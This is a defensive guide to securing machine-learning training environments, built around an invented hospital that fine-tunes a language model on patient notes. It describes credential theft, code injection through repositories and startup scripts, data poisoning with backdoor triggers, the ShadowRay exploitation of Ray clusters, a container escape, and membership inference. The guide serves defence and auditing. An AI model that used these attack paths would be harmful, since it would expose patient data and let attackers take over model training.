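# Securing AI training infrastructure against unauthorised access, injection, data theft, evasion and membership inference

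## What a training environment contains and the five ways it is attacked

To train a machine learning model, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers in the model until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. A training environment consists of the people, code, data stores, machines and registries through which an organisation trains a model. It attracts attackers because it holds, in one place, the data in readable form, the model itself, and the passwords that connect one system to the next. Five kinds of attack concern anyone securing it: unauthorised access, injection of code or data, theft of training data, evasion, and membership inference.

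An invented hospital group wants a language model that reads referral letters from family doctors and proposes an urgency level, which a nurse then confirms or changes. The group downloads a general-purpose model with 8 billion adjustable numbers from a public hub and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 200,000 of its own patient notes, each with the urgency level that staff chose at the time. Some patients have several notes in the set. The group rents 64 graphics processors (GPUs) from a cloud provider, eight in each of eight machines. Staff at its hospitals use the finished model through an internal web service.

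### What training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. For a text x of T tokens and a model with weights θ it is

L(θ; x) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

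A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so a text that the model predicts well has a low loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise for each weight if that weight grew a little. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of notes, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss (θ ← θ − η∇_θL, where η sets the size of the step) and then takes the next batch. With one note per GPU in each step, one pass through the hospital's notes takes 3,125 steps.

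A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and training state at one moment of the run, and it lets engineers resume after a machine fails. At two bytes per weight, the hospital's model takes up 16 gigabytes. A full checkpoint can be several times larger because it also holds the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, but either fits on a laptop.

Several of the attacks involve the loss, the quantity that training reduces. An attacker who alters the notes changes that quantity. To fool the finished model, an attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find the change that raises the loss fastest. (In text, the gradient can only rank substitutions, because words can't be changed by small amounts.) An attacker who wants to know whether a particular note was in the training data can look at the loss on that note, because training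 lowered the loss on the notes it used. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a simple version of this test, which calls a record a member if its loss is below the average loss on the training examples. The test is crude, because a note made of stock phrases will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

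### One run, from patient notes to registered model

The run begins when an engineer exports the notes from the hospital's records system to a data store, typically a cloud storage folder. An attacker who can read that folder can use the patients' records without knowing anything about machine learning, and one who can write to it can change what the model learns.

A data scientist then tries out the preparation and training steps in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code and runs that code on a server. Notebooks are useful to an attacker mostly for the passwords in them. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks by Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red, a team that simulates intruders for client companies. In one scenario, the intruder takes over a data scientist's workstation, logs in to the company's training service as that person, and finds an unencrypted MLflow password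 in a notebook. The intruder uses the password to download the models from MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and stores the resulting models.

Once the steps work, the data scientist puts the training script in a code repository, which keeps every version. Write access to the repository can give an intruder control of the training machines. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the intruder finds an access token for the repository on a shared drive and edits one project file. The training environment fetches the new version and runs it, which gives the intruder a command line on the machine. Hawkins notes that teams commonly automate this fetching, so the change may run without anyone looking at it.

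The script reaches the GPUs through an orchestrator, software such as Ray or Kubernetes that accepts training jobs and distributes them across many machines. Anyone who can submit a job can run code on those machines, and attackers have done so on Ray clusters left open to the internet. The hospital's 64 GPUs and the computers around them hold the notes and the weights in usable form while the job runs. The computers often also hold credentials for other systems in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program.

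As the job runs, it writes checkpoints, logs and finally the finished model to an artifact store. The hospital's team compares the results of several runs and enters the best model in the model registry, which records model versions and supplies them for deployment. A thief can also use the registry to find which of the many files is worth taking. Hawkins lists the minimum rights needed for each attack on SageMaker, Amazon's training service, and an auditor can use the list directly. Stealing a registered model requires read-only access to SageMaker and its underlying storage. Replacing the model requires write access to the storage, but still only read access to SageMaker. Strict permissions on the registry therefore offer little protection if those on the underlying storage folder are loose. Besides misclassifying inputs, a replacement model in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can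 carry instructions that run when a program loads the file.

All of these scenarios come from authorised tests and start from valid credentials, or from initial access that soon leads to them. They are good evidence that the attack paths exist in working companies, but they don't show how often criminals use these paths.

### Five attacks and two routes

Unauthorised access is the use of any part of the environment without permission for that use, including by an employee whose permission covers something else. The intruder may only want to use the GPUs.

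Injection takes two forms, code injection and data poisoning. Code injection makes the training environment run the attacker's instructions, through an edited script, a malicious software package or a model file. Data poisoning adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the hospital's model might work normally except that it marks every letter containing a certain odd phrase as urgent. The two forms need different defences, because a poisoned note is ordinary text and a malware scanner will not flag it.

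Data theft means reading or copying training data from anywhere the environment keeps it, including the data store and temporary copies on the training machines.

Unauthorised access, injection and data theft act on the training environment, so a defender can look for them in permissions, logs and file fingerprints. Evasion and membership inference act through the finished model. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model will misjudge, such as a referral letter worded to push a patient up the queue. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. An attacker can do both with what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Every nurse in the hospital group has query access, so the access log will record only permitted use.

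Evasion and membership inference still belong in an account of training because the weaknesses they exploit arise there. One explanation Vassilev and colleagues give for evasion, at least in image recognition, is that models rely on features that do not match human perception. Membership inference exploits neural networks' tendency to memorise their training examples. The better defences are also applied during training. Adversarial training adds crafted inputs with their correct labels to the examples, and differential privacy limits how far any one record can change what training produces. Securing the environment does not replace these defences. The NIST taxonomy warns that a team can keep its data encrypted throughout training and still release a model from which an outsider can extract information about that data.

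How much weight a defender should give each route depends largely on the attacker's access. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, judge that cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model if the attacker has cyber access. An attacker already inside the hospital's storage can read the notes directly and has no reason to infer membership from losses. Evasion and membership inference are the routes left to an attacker who can reach only the web service.

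The table lists the hospital's assets and the attacks on each. It sorts the harm into the three categories security auditors usually use. Confidentiality is lost when the wrong people learn something, integrity when data or behaviour is no longer what its owners intended, and availability when people who need a system cannot use it.

| Asset | Attacks | Harm to confidentiality | Harm to integrity | Harm to availability |
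|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 patient notes in the data store | Theft, poisoning, deletion | Outsiders read patients' records | The model learns wrong urgency levels or a backdoor | Training waits until staff restore the notes |
| Notebooks and code repository | Theft of passwords, code injection | Passwords open other systems | Training runs the attacker's instructions | A damaged script stops the run |
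| Downloaded base model and software packages | Code injection, backdoor | Hostile code sends notes out | A backdoor may survive fine-tuning | Hostile code crashes the job |
| Orchestrator and 64 GPUs | Unauthorised jobs, reading of memory and disks | Notes, weights and credentials leak | An intruder changes a run in progress | The hospital pays for computing it cannot use |
| Checkpoints in the artifact store | Theft, replacement, deletion | The weights leave the group | Training resumes from altered weights | The run starts again from the beginning |
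| Model registry | Theft, replacement of the approved version | An intruder learns which model to steal | Hospitals receive a model that nobody approved | No version is ready to deploy |
| Finished model behind the web service | Evasion, membership inference, costly queries | Someone learns that a patient's note was in the training data | A letter gets the wrong urgency level | The service slows or stops |

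The harm described in the confidentiality entry for the finished model depends on which notes the hospital used for training. With a general set of notes, the attack reveals that a person was a patient of the group, which may be mild compared with the theft of the notes themselves. If the hospital had trained only on notes from its cancer wards, the same attack would disclose a diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues make this point with a study of patients who have a rare disease, where being included already has privacy implications.

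### How one attack makes another easier

An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, craft an evasive input and test it as often as he likes on his own machine, so the hospital sees only the final attempt. Hawkins lists evasion among the uses of a stolen model, along with copying it for a competing product and adding a backdoor before passing it on. In the NIST taxonomy, the theft turns a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only submit queries, into a white-box attack, in which he has full knowledge of the system. In a gray-box attack he has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights.

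Stealing the file is also better for the attacker than model extraction, which means reconstructing the model from its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction yields at best a model that performs similarly.

But keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection against evasion. Recent black-box methods typically evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also craft inputs on a substitute model and use them against the target. The hospital is more exposed than average because it started from a public model, so an attacker can download a closely related model without breaking into anything. Guarding the checkpoints makes evasion harder, and limiting queries makes it harder still, but neither removes the weakness.

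Poisoning can also weaken privacy. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks and defences, cite experiments in which poisoned training data made a model significantly more vulnerable to membership inference. At the hospital, an intruder with only write access to the notes might therefore still learn something about records he cannot read. Attackers also use membership inference to extract training text. They have the model generate many passages, then use a membership test to pick out those that come from the training data.

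Some of these interactions hinder the attacker. Wang and Luan also point to a result in which a backdoor in a model reduced the success of later model extraction, so simply adding up the risks could be misleading.

The links that start from unauthorised access are the most general. A single stolen password can give an attacker access to the notes, the script, the GPUs and the weights, which is a good reason to deal with access first.

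### The grouping beside NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy covers many of the same attacks but organises them differently. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive systems, which assign labels or values, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. The attacker's goals for both are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets round the developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. They list supply-chain attacks under a separate heading.

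The largest difference is scope. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platform to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". It therefore has no class for unauthorised access or the direct theft of training data. An auditor using only its index would not be prompted to check who can read the hospital's storage folder, although the text does mention access controls as a defence against poisoning.

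For the attacks that both groupings contain, the words do not always match:

- Code injection has no single equivalent. The nearest entries are "source code control", which the taxonomy lists as a capability of the attacker, and supply-chain model poisoning (identifier NISTAML.051), which includes malicious code in components from suppliers.
- "Model poisoning" in the NIST sense covers direct changes to a model's parameters. Hawkins uses the phrase for a model file with executable commands inside, which by its effect is code injection.
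- "Privacy" is the taxonomy's heading for leaks of the model's weights and architecture as well as of personal data. Traditional security taxonomies would more often speak of confidentiality. Membership inference (NISTAML.033) comes under this heading.
- Evasion (NISTAML.022) appears in the index for predictive systems only. In the generative index, prompt injection occupies much of the same place. The hospital's model is generative by construction, but it assigns urgency levels, and for that use the predictive entry is the one that fits.

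Wang and Luan sort attacks by direction: data to model, model to data, data to data, or model to model. Their scheme shows clearly how harm travels between data and models, but it has no category for attacks on the orchestrator or the registry. They also deliberately give classical evasion little space in their survey.

The current NIST edition dates from March 2025 and follows a first version from January 2024. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reported that the new edition renamed the "abuse" class "misuse" and gave data poisoning and model poisoning separate parts in the supply-chain section. NIST said at publication that it planned annual updates, but the official page for Vassilev and colleagues' report still offers the 2025 edition and names no successor. A June 2025 note on that page records an error on page x, which contains part of the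 index of attack identifiers, so anyone who copies identifiers into an audit checklist should check them against the body of the document.

NIST is filling the gap on platform security in other documents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, and Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* lists the security of AI system components as one of its three focus areas. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency also plans guidance on responding to incidents that involve training data, models and their supporting infrastructure.

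## Closing off unauthorised access: exposed services, stolen credentials and insiders

### Choosing the attacker to plan for

Access controls cost money and slow people down, so a defender has to decide which attackers to plan for. Stopping an intelligence service takes stricter measures than stopping a hobbyist, and those measures would leave a hospital's data team unable to work. RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, provides a common scale for this decision. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level for each. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

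| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of controls added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive actions |
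| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It generally assigns a control to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack the control blocks. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists of controls for the lower levels are therefore more dependable. RAND offers all five lists as guidance, so an auditor can't certify a system as "SL3"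 by confirming that every listed control is in place.

Two publications build on the scale without changing its definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the 2024 levels "weight security levels" and adds five "insight security levels" for techniques and design knowledge, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An organisation may choose different levels for its weights and its insights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, turns the highest level into detailed requirements. These are designed to withstand an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

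The design keeps the weights in an isolated zone and physically limits how much data can leave it. This suits very large models. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy out one terabyte of weights, but only a day and a half to copy out the hospital's 16 gigabytes.

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights, so they also fit the hospital imperfectly. The hospital's model began as a public download, and its patient notes are worth more to a thief than anything training added to the weights. The hospital can still use RAND's classes of attacker by applying them to the notes. Its likely attackers include criminal groups and its own staff, which points to SL3 for the notes and for every system that can read them. SL2 would be too low because it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. But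 RAND advises organisations to get one level working before paying for the next, so the hospital should start by completing SL2 everywhere.

Security Level 3 (SL3) is a reasonable minimum for a frontier laboratory, which develops the most capable models, though *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met that level at the time. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Developers plan stronger security for models they consider more dangerous. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends SL4 for models that can automate machine learning research, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

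RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024, but Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach it within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to develop, so a laboratory that may need SL5 has to start on them early. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility, but it is designed to run finished models on fixed software and would not suit training.

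### Exposed services: the case of Ray

Many intruders get in through services that don't require a password. The best-documented example is Ray, an open-source orchestrator. Users submit a job to its job interface with the command that starts it, and Ray runs that command on the cluster. For years Ray did not check who had sent the job, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run code on the cluster. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this behaviour as CVE-2023-48022.

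Ray's maintainers at Anyscale dispute that it is a flaw. They argue that Ray exists to run the code people submit and belongs inside a strictly controlled network, so whoever deploys it must provide security from outside Ray. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that, for Anyscale's users, this means every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work.

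The argument is sound for a cluster whose boundary holds, but relying on it leaves that boundary as the only barrier, and one wrong firewall rule removes it. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, object that many users never follow the maintainers' advice, and that a disputed flaw has no patched version to install. A team can therefore keep Ray up to date and still run an open cluster.

Attackers have exploited such clusters in two known campaigns. Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo Security, reported the original ShadowRay campaign in March 2024, having seen attackers use the flaw since late 2023. The attackers had broken into thousands of servers, mined cryptocurrency on them, stolen passwords and keys, and copied data from running AI workloads.

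A different group, using the name IronErn440, carried out ShadowRay 2.0, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The group sent test jobs to many addresses. Any machine that ran the job contacted a server the attackers were watching, which showed them that they could control that machine. They then used Ray's own scheduler to place their software on every machine in the cluster, and used captured clusters to look for new victims.

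To stay unnoticed, the intruders often used only about 60% of a cluster's processing power and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while the mining software occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an Nvidia A100, a GPU the attackers favoured, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, 64 GPUs cost about $4,600 to $6,100 a day, so an intruder on the hospital's cluster could waste a lot of money before anyone questioned the bill.

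Taking down the attackers' accounts achieved little. Captured machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting service. GitLab removed the group's repository on 5 November, and by 10 November the group had moved to GitHub, a rival service. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours.

Besides mining, the attackers took database passwords from job settings, including one with full control of a production database. One compromised server was connected to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Wiz, another security company, lists such files among the things stolen, but Lumelsky and Elbaz's account establishes only that the intruders had access to them and could have taken them. Oligo and Wiz both sell security products, but the captured scripts and job histories that Oligo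 published are direct evidence of how the campaign worked.

The number of victims is much less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz variously give the number of Ray servers visible from the internet as "over 200,000" and "more than 230,000". They compare this with "a few thousand" in the original campaign, but a caption describes the rise as tenfold, which would imply about 20,000 at the start. Some of the servers are honeypots, which researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. The figures show that Ray is often visible from the internet, but they don't measure how many clusters are open or have been broken into.

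### The browser-borne flaw in Ray

CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw, mainly threatened developers who ran Ray on their own computers. Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any whose User-Agent, the label a browser uses to identify itself, began with "Mozilla". Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a page's script change that label.

An attacker also had to get past the browser's rule that a page may not freely interact with a different site. DNS rebinding does this by pointing the attacker's web address first to the attacker's server and then to the developer's machine. Because the address stays the same, the browser treats both as the same site. A developer who opened a malicious page, or merely received a malicious advertisement, could then run the attacker's commands without meaning to. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,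 rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

| | CVE-2023-48022 | CVE-2025-62593 |
|---|---|---|
| Route of attack | Direct network access to the job interface | A web page open in Firefox or Safari |
| Typical victim | A cluster reachable from the internet | Ray on a developer's own computer |
| Corrected version | None, as the maintainers dispute the flaw | 2.52.0, released 26 November 2025 |
| Main remedy | A private network and token authentication | An upgrade, with token authentication as a further barrier |

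The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the browser-borne flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. The listing is evidence that attackers have used the flaw, but it does not indicate how often.

Version 2.52.0 also introduced token authentication, which makes Ray refuse jobs that arrive without a secret token. This helps against both flaws, because a malicious page can't read the token and a stranger on the network doesn't have it. But it is optional, though Saglam says Anyscale is working to make it the default. A cluster that runs the latest version with authentication off and its dashboard open to the internet would pass a check for CVE-2025-62593 and still be an easy target for an attack like ShadowRay.

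### Stolen credentials: from a notebook or repository to the registry

Closing every exposed service does not stop an intruder who logs in as someone else. Besides the notebook and repository attacks already described, Hawkins and his IBM colleagues gained access by using keys left in public code repositories and by sending deceptive messages. The table lists what each path required. Azure ML is Microsoft's equivalent of Amazon's SageMaker, and S3 is the storage that holds SageMaker's model files.

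| Where the intruder starts | Access the credential must give | What the intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist's workstation, then a notebook | The data scientist's Azure ML login, then an MLflow password saved in the notebook | Copies of the models in MLflow's registry |
| A repository token on a shared drive | Permission to change training code; no Amazon login | Control of a SageMaker machine when it runs the changed code |
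| Amazon keys in a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | Full control of a notebook's machine |
| Amazon keys in a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | Copies of the registered models |
| Amazon keys with wider storage rights | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to S3 | Replacement of a registered model |
| A data scientist deceived into approving a login | That person's Azure access token | Copying and replacement of models in Azure ML |

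The path from the public GitHub account uses startup scripts. An administrator can attach a script to a SageMaker notebook, and the service runs it whenever the notebook's machine starts. The intruder stops the notebook, attaches their own script and restarts the notebook, and the script runs with full rights over the machine. Taking administrative rights away from data scientists closes this path but none of the others.

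An attack through the repository is the easiest to overlook because the intruder never logs in to Amazon. The altered code runs with the SageMaker machine's permissions, so someone reviewing only the Amazon accounts would find nothing wrong. The intruder can then use credentials in that machine's environment variables to reach the registry or the data stores.

The deception in the Azure case exploits a sign-in method meant for devices without a keyboard, such as televisions. The attacker starts a login, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page. The victim may also complete multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a phone prompt). The attacker then receives the resulting access token. Multifactor authentication is necessary, but it can't protect people who approve a login they didn't start.

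### Insiders: the Ding case

An insider can steal data without stolen credentials. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded material to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one technology company in China and was founding another. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

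A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, and a new indictment in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts.

Ding's method would have worked in many organisations with good passwords and a well-configured firewall, because he used his own logins and copying text into a note is ordinary office work. He stole technical documentation, which RAND's 2024 levels do not cover but the newer insight levels do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as central to protecting this kind of knowledge. Under compartmentalisation, each person can open only the parts of a project they need for their job.

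RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access to model weights and giving those who remain an interface that lets them use a model without copying its files. Some of the experts thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues go further for SL5, requiring two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

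The hospital can adopt parts of this easily because its training team is small and few members need to open all 200,000 notes. An insider might also try to sabotage a model, as ByteDance accused an intern of doing in 2024. Requiring someone other than the author to approve each change makes both theft and sabotage harder, because an insider then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

### The controls, in order

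The evidence for the following controls comes from attack reports and expert judgement, not from measured reductions in break-ins. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure is valuable, and each control blocks at least one step that attackers or testers have taken. The order matters because each control depends on the ones before it.

#### Inventory

The hospital's inventory should list every service, machine, data store, account and copy of the weights in the training environment, each with an owner, because the hospital can't protect a machine it has forgotten. The cloud provider's billing and configuration records are a better starting point than people's memories, since they include things like an old test cluster that nobody deleted.

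Old software also remains in less visible places. Saglam advises Ray users to check lockfiles, which fix the exact version a project installs, and base images, the templates teams use to build new machines. Automated test machines and long-lived notebook environments need the same checks. Once a team has the list, the easiest improvement is to shorten it. Hawkins recommends deleting machines and model files that nobody needs and shutting down the rest of the machines on a schedule.

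#### Private networks

Notebooks, the Ray dashboard, MLflow and the data stores should not be reachable from outside the network. Staff should connect through a gateway that checks who they are. Inside the network, Ray's job interface should accept connections only from the few machines that submit jobs. Otherwise, a nurse's infected desktop would have the same access to Ray as the training team.

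Configuration can undo this work. A service can accept connections only from its own machine, from one chosen network, or from every network the machine is on. Engineers often choose the last option because it gets rid of connection problems, but Saglam warns Ray users against it, as do Lumelsky and Elbaz.

Outgoing connections deserve equal care. The machines captured in ShadowRay 2.0 had to contact the attackers' servers, download software and report to mining services. Restricting the machines to approved destinations would have interrupted each of those steps. But the list has to be narrow, because the attackers hosted their files on GitLab and GitHub, which many training teams use every day. The hospital could copy approved packages to an internal server and block the public sites from the cluster.

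#### Authentication

Every service should identify its users, even inside the private network. For Ray, that means turning on token authentication on developers' laptops as well as the shared cluster. If staff need to open the dashboard from elsewhere, Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend putting it behind a proxy that checks each user's authorisation.

People should log in with multifactor authentication, preferably using the hardware security keys that RAND includes at SL2. A hardware key responds only to the genuine site, so a copied login page can't get a usable response from it. Keys do not stop the code deception described above, so the hospital should disable the sign-in method it exploits for anyone who doesn't need it.

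#### Short-lived credentials

A password saved in a notebook may still work years after its owner has left. It is better to issue each person or job a credential that expires after a few hours. Instead of containing a password, the notebook then requests access from a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and logs each use. If a tool still needs a long-lived repository token, Hawkins advises giving the token an expiry date.

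Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a copied credential, but it gives little protection while the attacker controls the machine that receives new ones. In ShadowRay 2.0, one attacker's connection stayed open for 22 hours. If credentials on that machine had expired every hour, the attacker could have collected each replacement. Responders therefore have to cut the attacker off from the machine before they replace its credentials.

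#### Least privilege

Each account should have only the permissions its work requires. This applies to programs as much as to people. The hospital could give the training job an identity with permission to read the notes and write checkpoints, and give a separate release process permission to add models to the registry. Data scientists would then need none of these permissions themselves.

Under this arrangement, a data scientist who can submit any code to the production training job can still copy the notes, even without direct access to the storage folder. The job runs his code with its own permissions, which include reading the notes. The hospital should run experiments under an identity that can't read the full set of notes, and accept production jobs only if a second person has approved the code.

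#### Separate administrator accounts

If an engineer uses the same account to administer the cluster and read email, a single deceptive message can compromise the hospital's whole training environment. Hawkins recommends a separate administrative account for training systems, with its credentials held in a privileged access management system, which typically issues them for a limited time and records who used them. The engineer should not log in to that account on a computer used for email, since malware there could take over the administrative session.

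### What one stolen credential opens at the hospital

Suppose an attacker steals a data scientist's cloud login. Before the hospital applies the controls, the login works from anywhere and has full rights over the training service and its storage. An MLflow password is stored in one of the notebooks, Ray accepts jobs from the whole hospital network, and production machines run new code as soon as someone saves it. After the hospital applies them, the login works only from managed laptops on the private network and expires after eight hours.

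| Part of the training environment | Before the controls | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patient notes | Can read, change and delete all 200,000 | Can read a de-identified sample of 2,000 |
| Notebooks | Can open every project's notebooks and the saved password | Can open the victim's own notebooks, which contain no passwords |
| Code repository | Can change code that runs in production | Can propose a change that a colleague must approve |
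| Ray and the 64 GPUs | Can run any job on all 64 | Can run experiments on 8, without the full set of notes |
| Checkpoints | Can copy, replace or delete them | Can copy those from the victim's own experiments |
| Model registry | Can copy or replace the approved model | Can view names and test results |
| Administrative settings | Can create accounts and attach start-up scripts | No access |

An attacker who also controls the victim's laptop can still work from the approved network, waste eight GPUs, and propose a harmful change that a colleague might accept. The sample could also reveal something about patients if it was poorly de-identified. But the attacker can no longer take every note or replace the model in one evening, and each attempt to get further creates a request that somebody may notice.

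### Checks an auditor can run

Written policies are weak evidence that any of this is in place. The hospital's auditor should test the environment, with written permission and using only harmless actions, and keep the results.

- Scan the group's public addresses from outside its network, then compare the results with the inventory. A visible notebook, MLflow server or Ray dashboard is a failure, and so is any machine missing from the inventory.
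- From an ordinary office computer, try to open the Ray dashboard and submit a job that only prints a line of text. The network should block the connection. Repeat the test without a token from a machine that is allowed to connect, and Ray should refuse the job.
- Find every copy of Ray, including those in lockfiles, base images and old notebook environments. Each should be version 2.52.0 or later with token authentication switched on. Record the version and the setting separately, because the version number gives no assurance about CVE-2023-48022.
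- From a training machine, try to reach a harmless website that is not on the approved list. The connection should fail.
- Search notebooks, shared drives, environment variables and the full history of the code repositories for credentials. Staff should revoke every one that turns up, because deleting it from the latest version of a file leaves it in the history.
- List all active keys and tokens with their owners, creation dates and expiry dates. Ask for a written reason for any that never expires, and check the owners against the personnel department's list of leavers.
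- Export the permissions on the storage behind the model registry as well as those on the registry itself. Name every person and program that can write to either, and ask what work requires it.
- Choose three recent production runs and trace each to the exact version of the code it used. The records should show that someone other than the author approved that version before the run began.
- Give a tester a newly created data scientist account and half a day to attempt everything in the "before" column of the hospital's table. Any success shows which permission to remove, and the team should repeat the test after each major change to the cluster.

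## Isolating jobs and data on shared machines and accelerators

Access controls keep strangers out of the hospital's accounts, but on rented hardware a stranger may have their own valid account on the same machine. Cloud providers earn more when their machines are fully used, so they may run several customers' jobs on one computer, or even on one GPU.

Containers are the lightest way to keep customers on a shared machine apart. A container gives a program its own libraries and view of files and processes, but all the containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor stops it from accessing other virtual machines on the same hardware. GPU partitioning divides one accelerator among several jobs, which either take turns or each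 get a fixed share.

### The container escape of 2025

Training teams like containers because containers let them run their own software on someone else's machine. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on Alps, a Swiss research supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs. A user names a container in a short settings file, and the scheduler starts the training program inside it on every machine the job needs. As each container starts, small programs called hooks insert the files and settings it needs to use the GPUs and the network at full speed.

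Hooks can be dangerous because they may run outside the container with high privileges. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to Nvidia's GPUs, had one such hook. It ran with full rights over the host machine but accepted settings from the container image, the file from which a container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed that whoever built the image could make the hook run their own code on the host. They could then read or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine.

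The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affected versions up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one optional mode. An attacker needed someone to run the image, but the machine did not have to be reachable from the internet. INCIBE lists the severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia announced the fix, version 1.17.8, in July. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could disable the hook.

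CISA assessed the flaw on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details, and listed no known exploitation in MITRE's official record. That assessment was too early to show whether attackers used the flaw later. Wiz had found a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had used flaws of this kind to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than relying on containers alone.

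Container escapes are a risk to the hospital even on machines it doesn't share. If a data scientist runs a public container image on a training machine, the image's author could escape the container and gain control of the host and every credential on it.

### Virtual machines and direct memory access

An attacker normally needs a flaw in the hypervisor to escape a virtual machine, and a hypervisor offers far fewer openings than a shared kernel. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, released fixes for several hypervisor flaws that attackers were already exploiting. One let an administrator of a virtual machine run code on the host.

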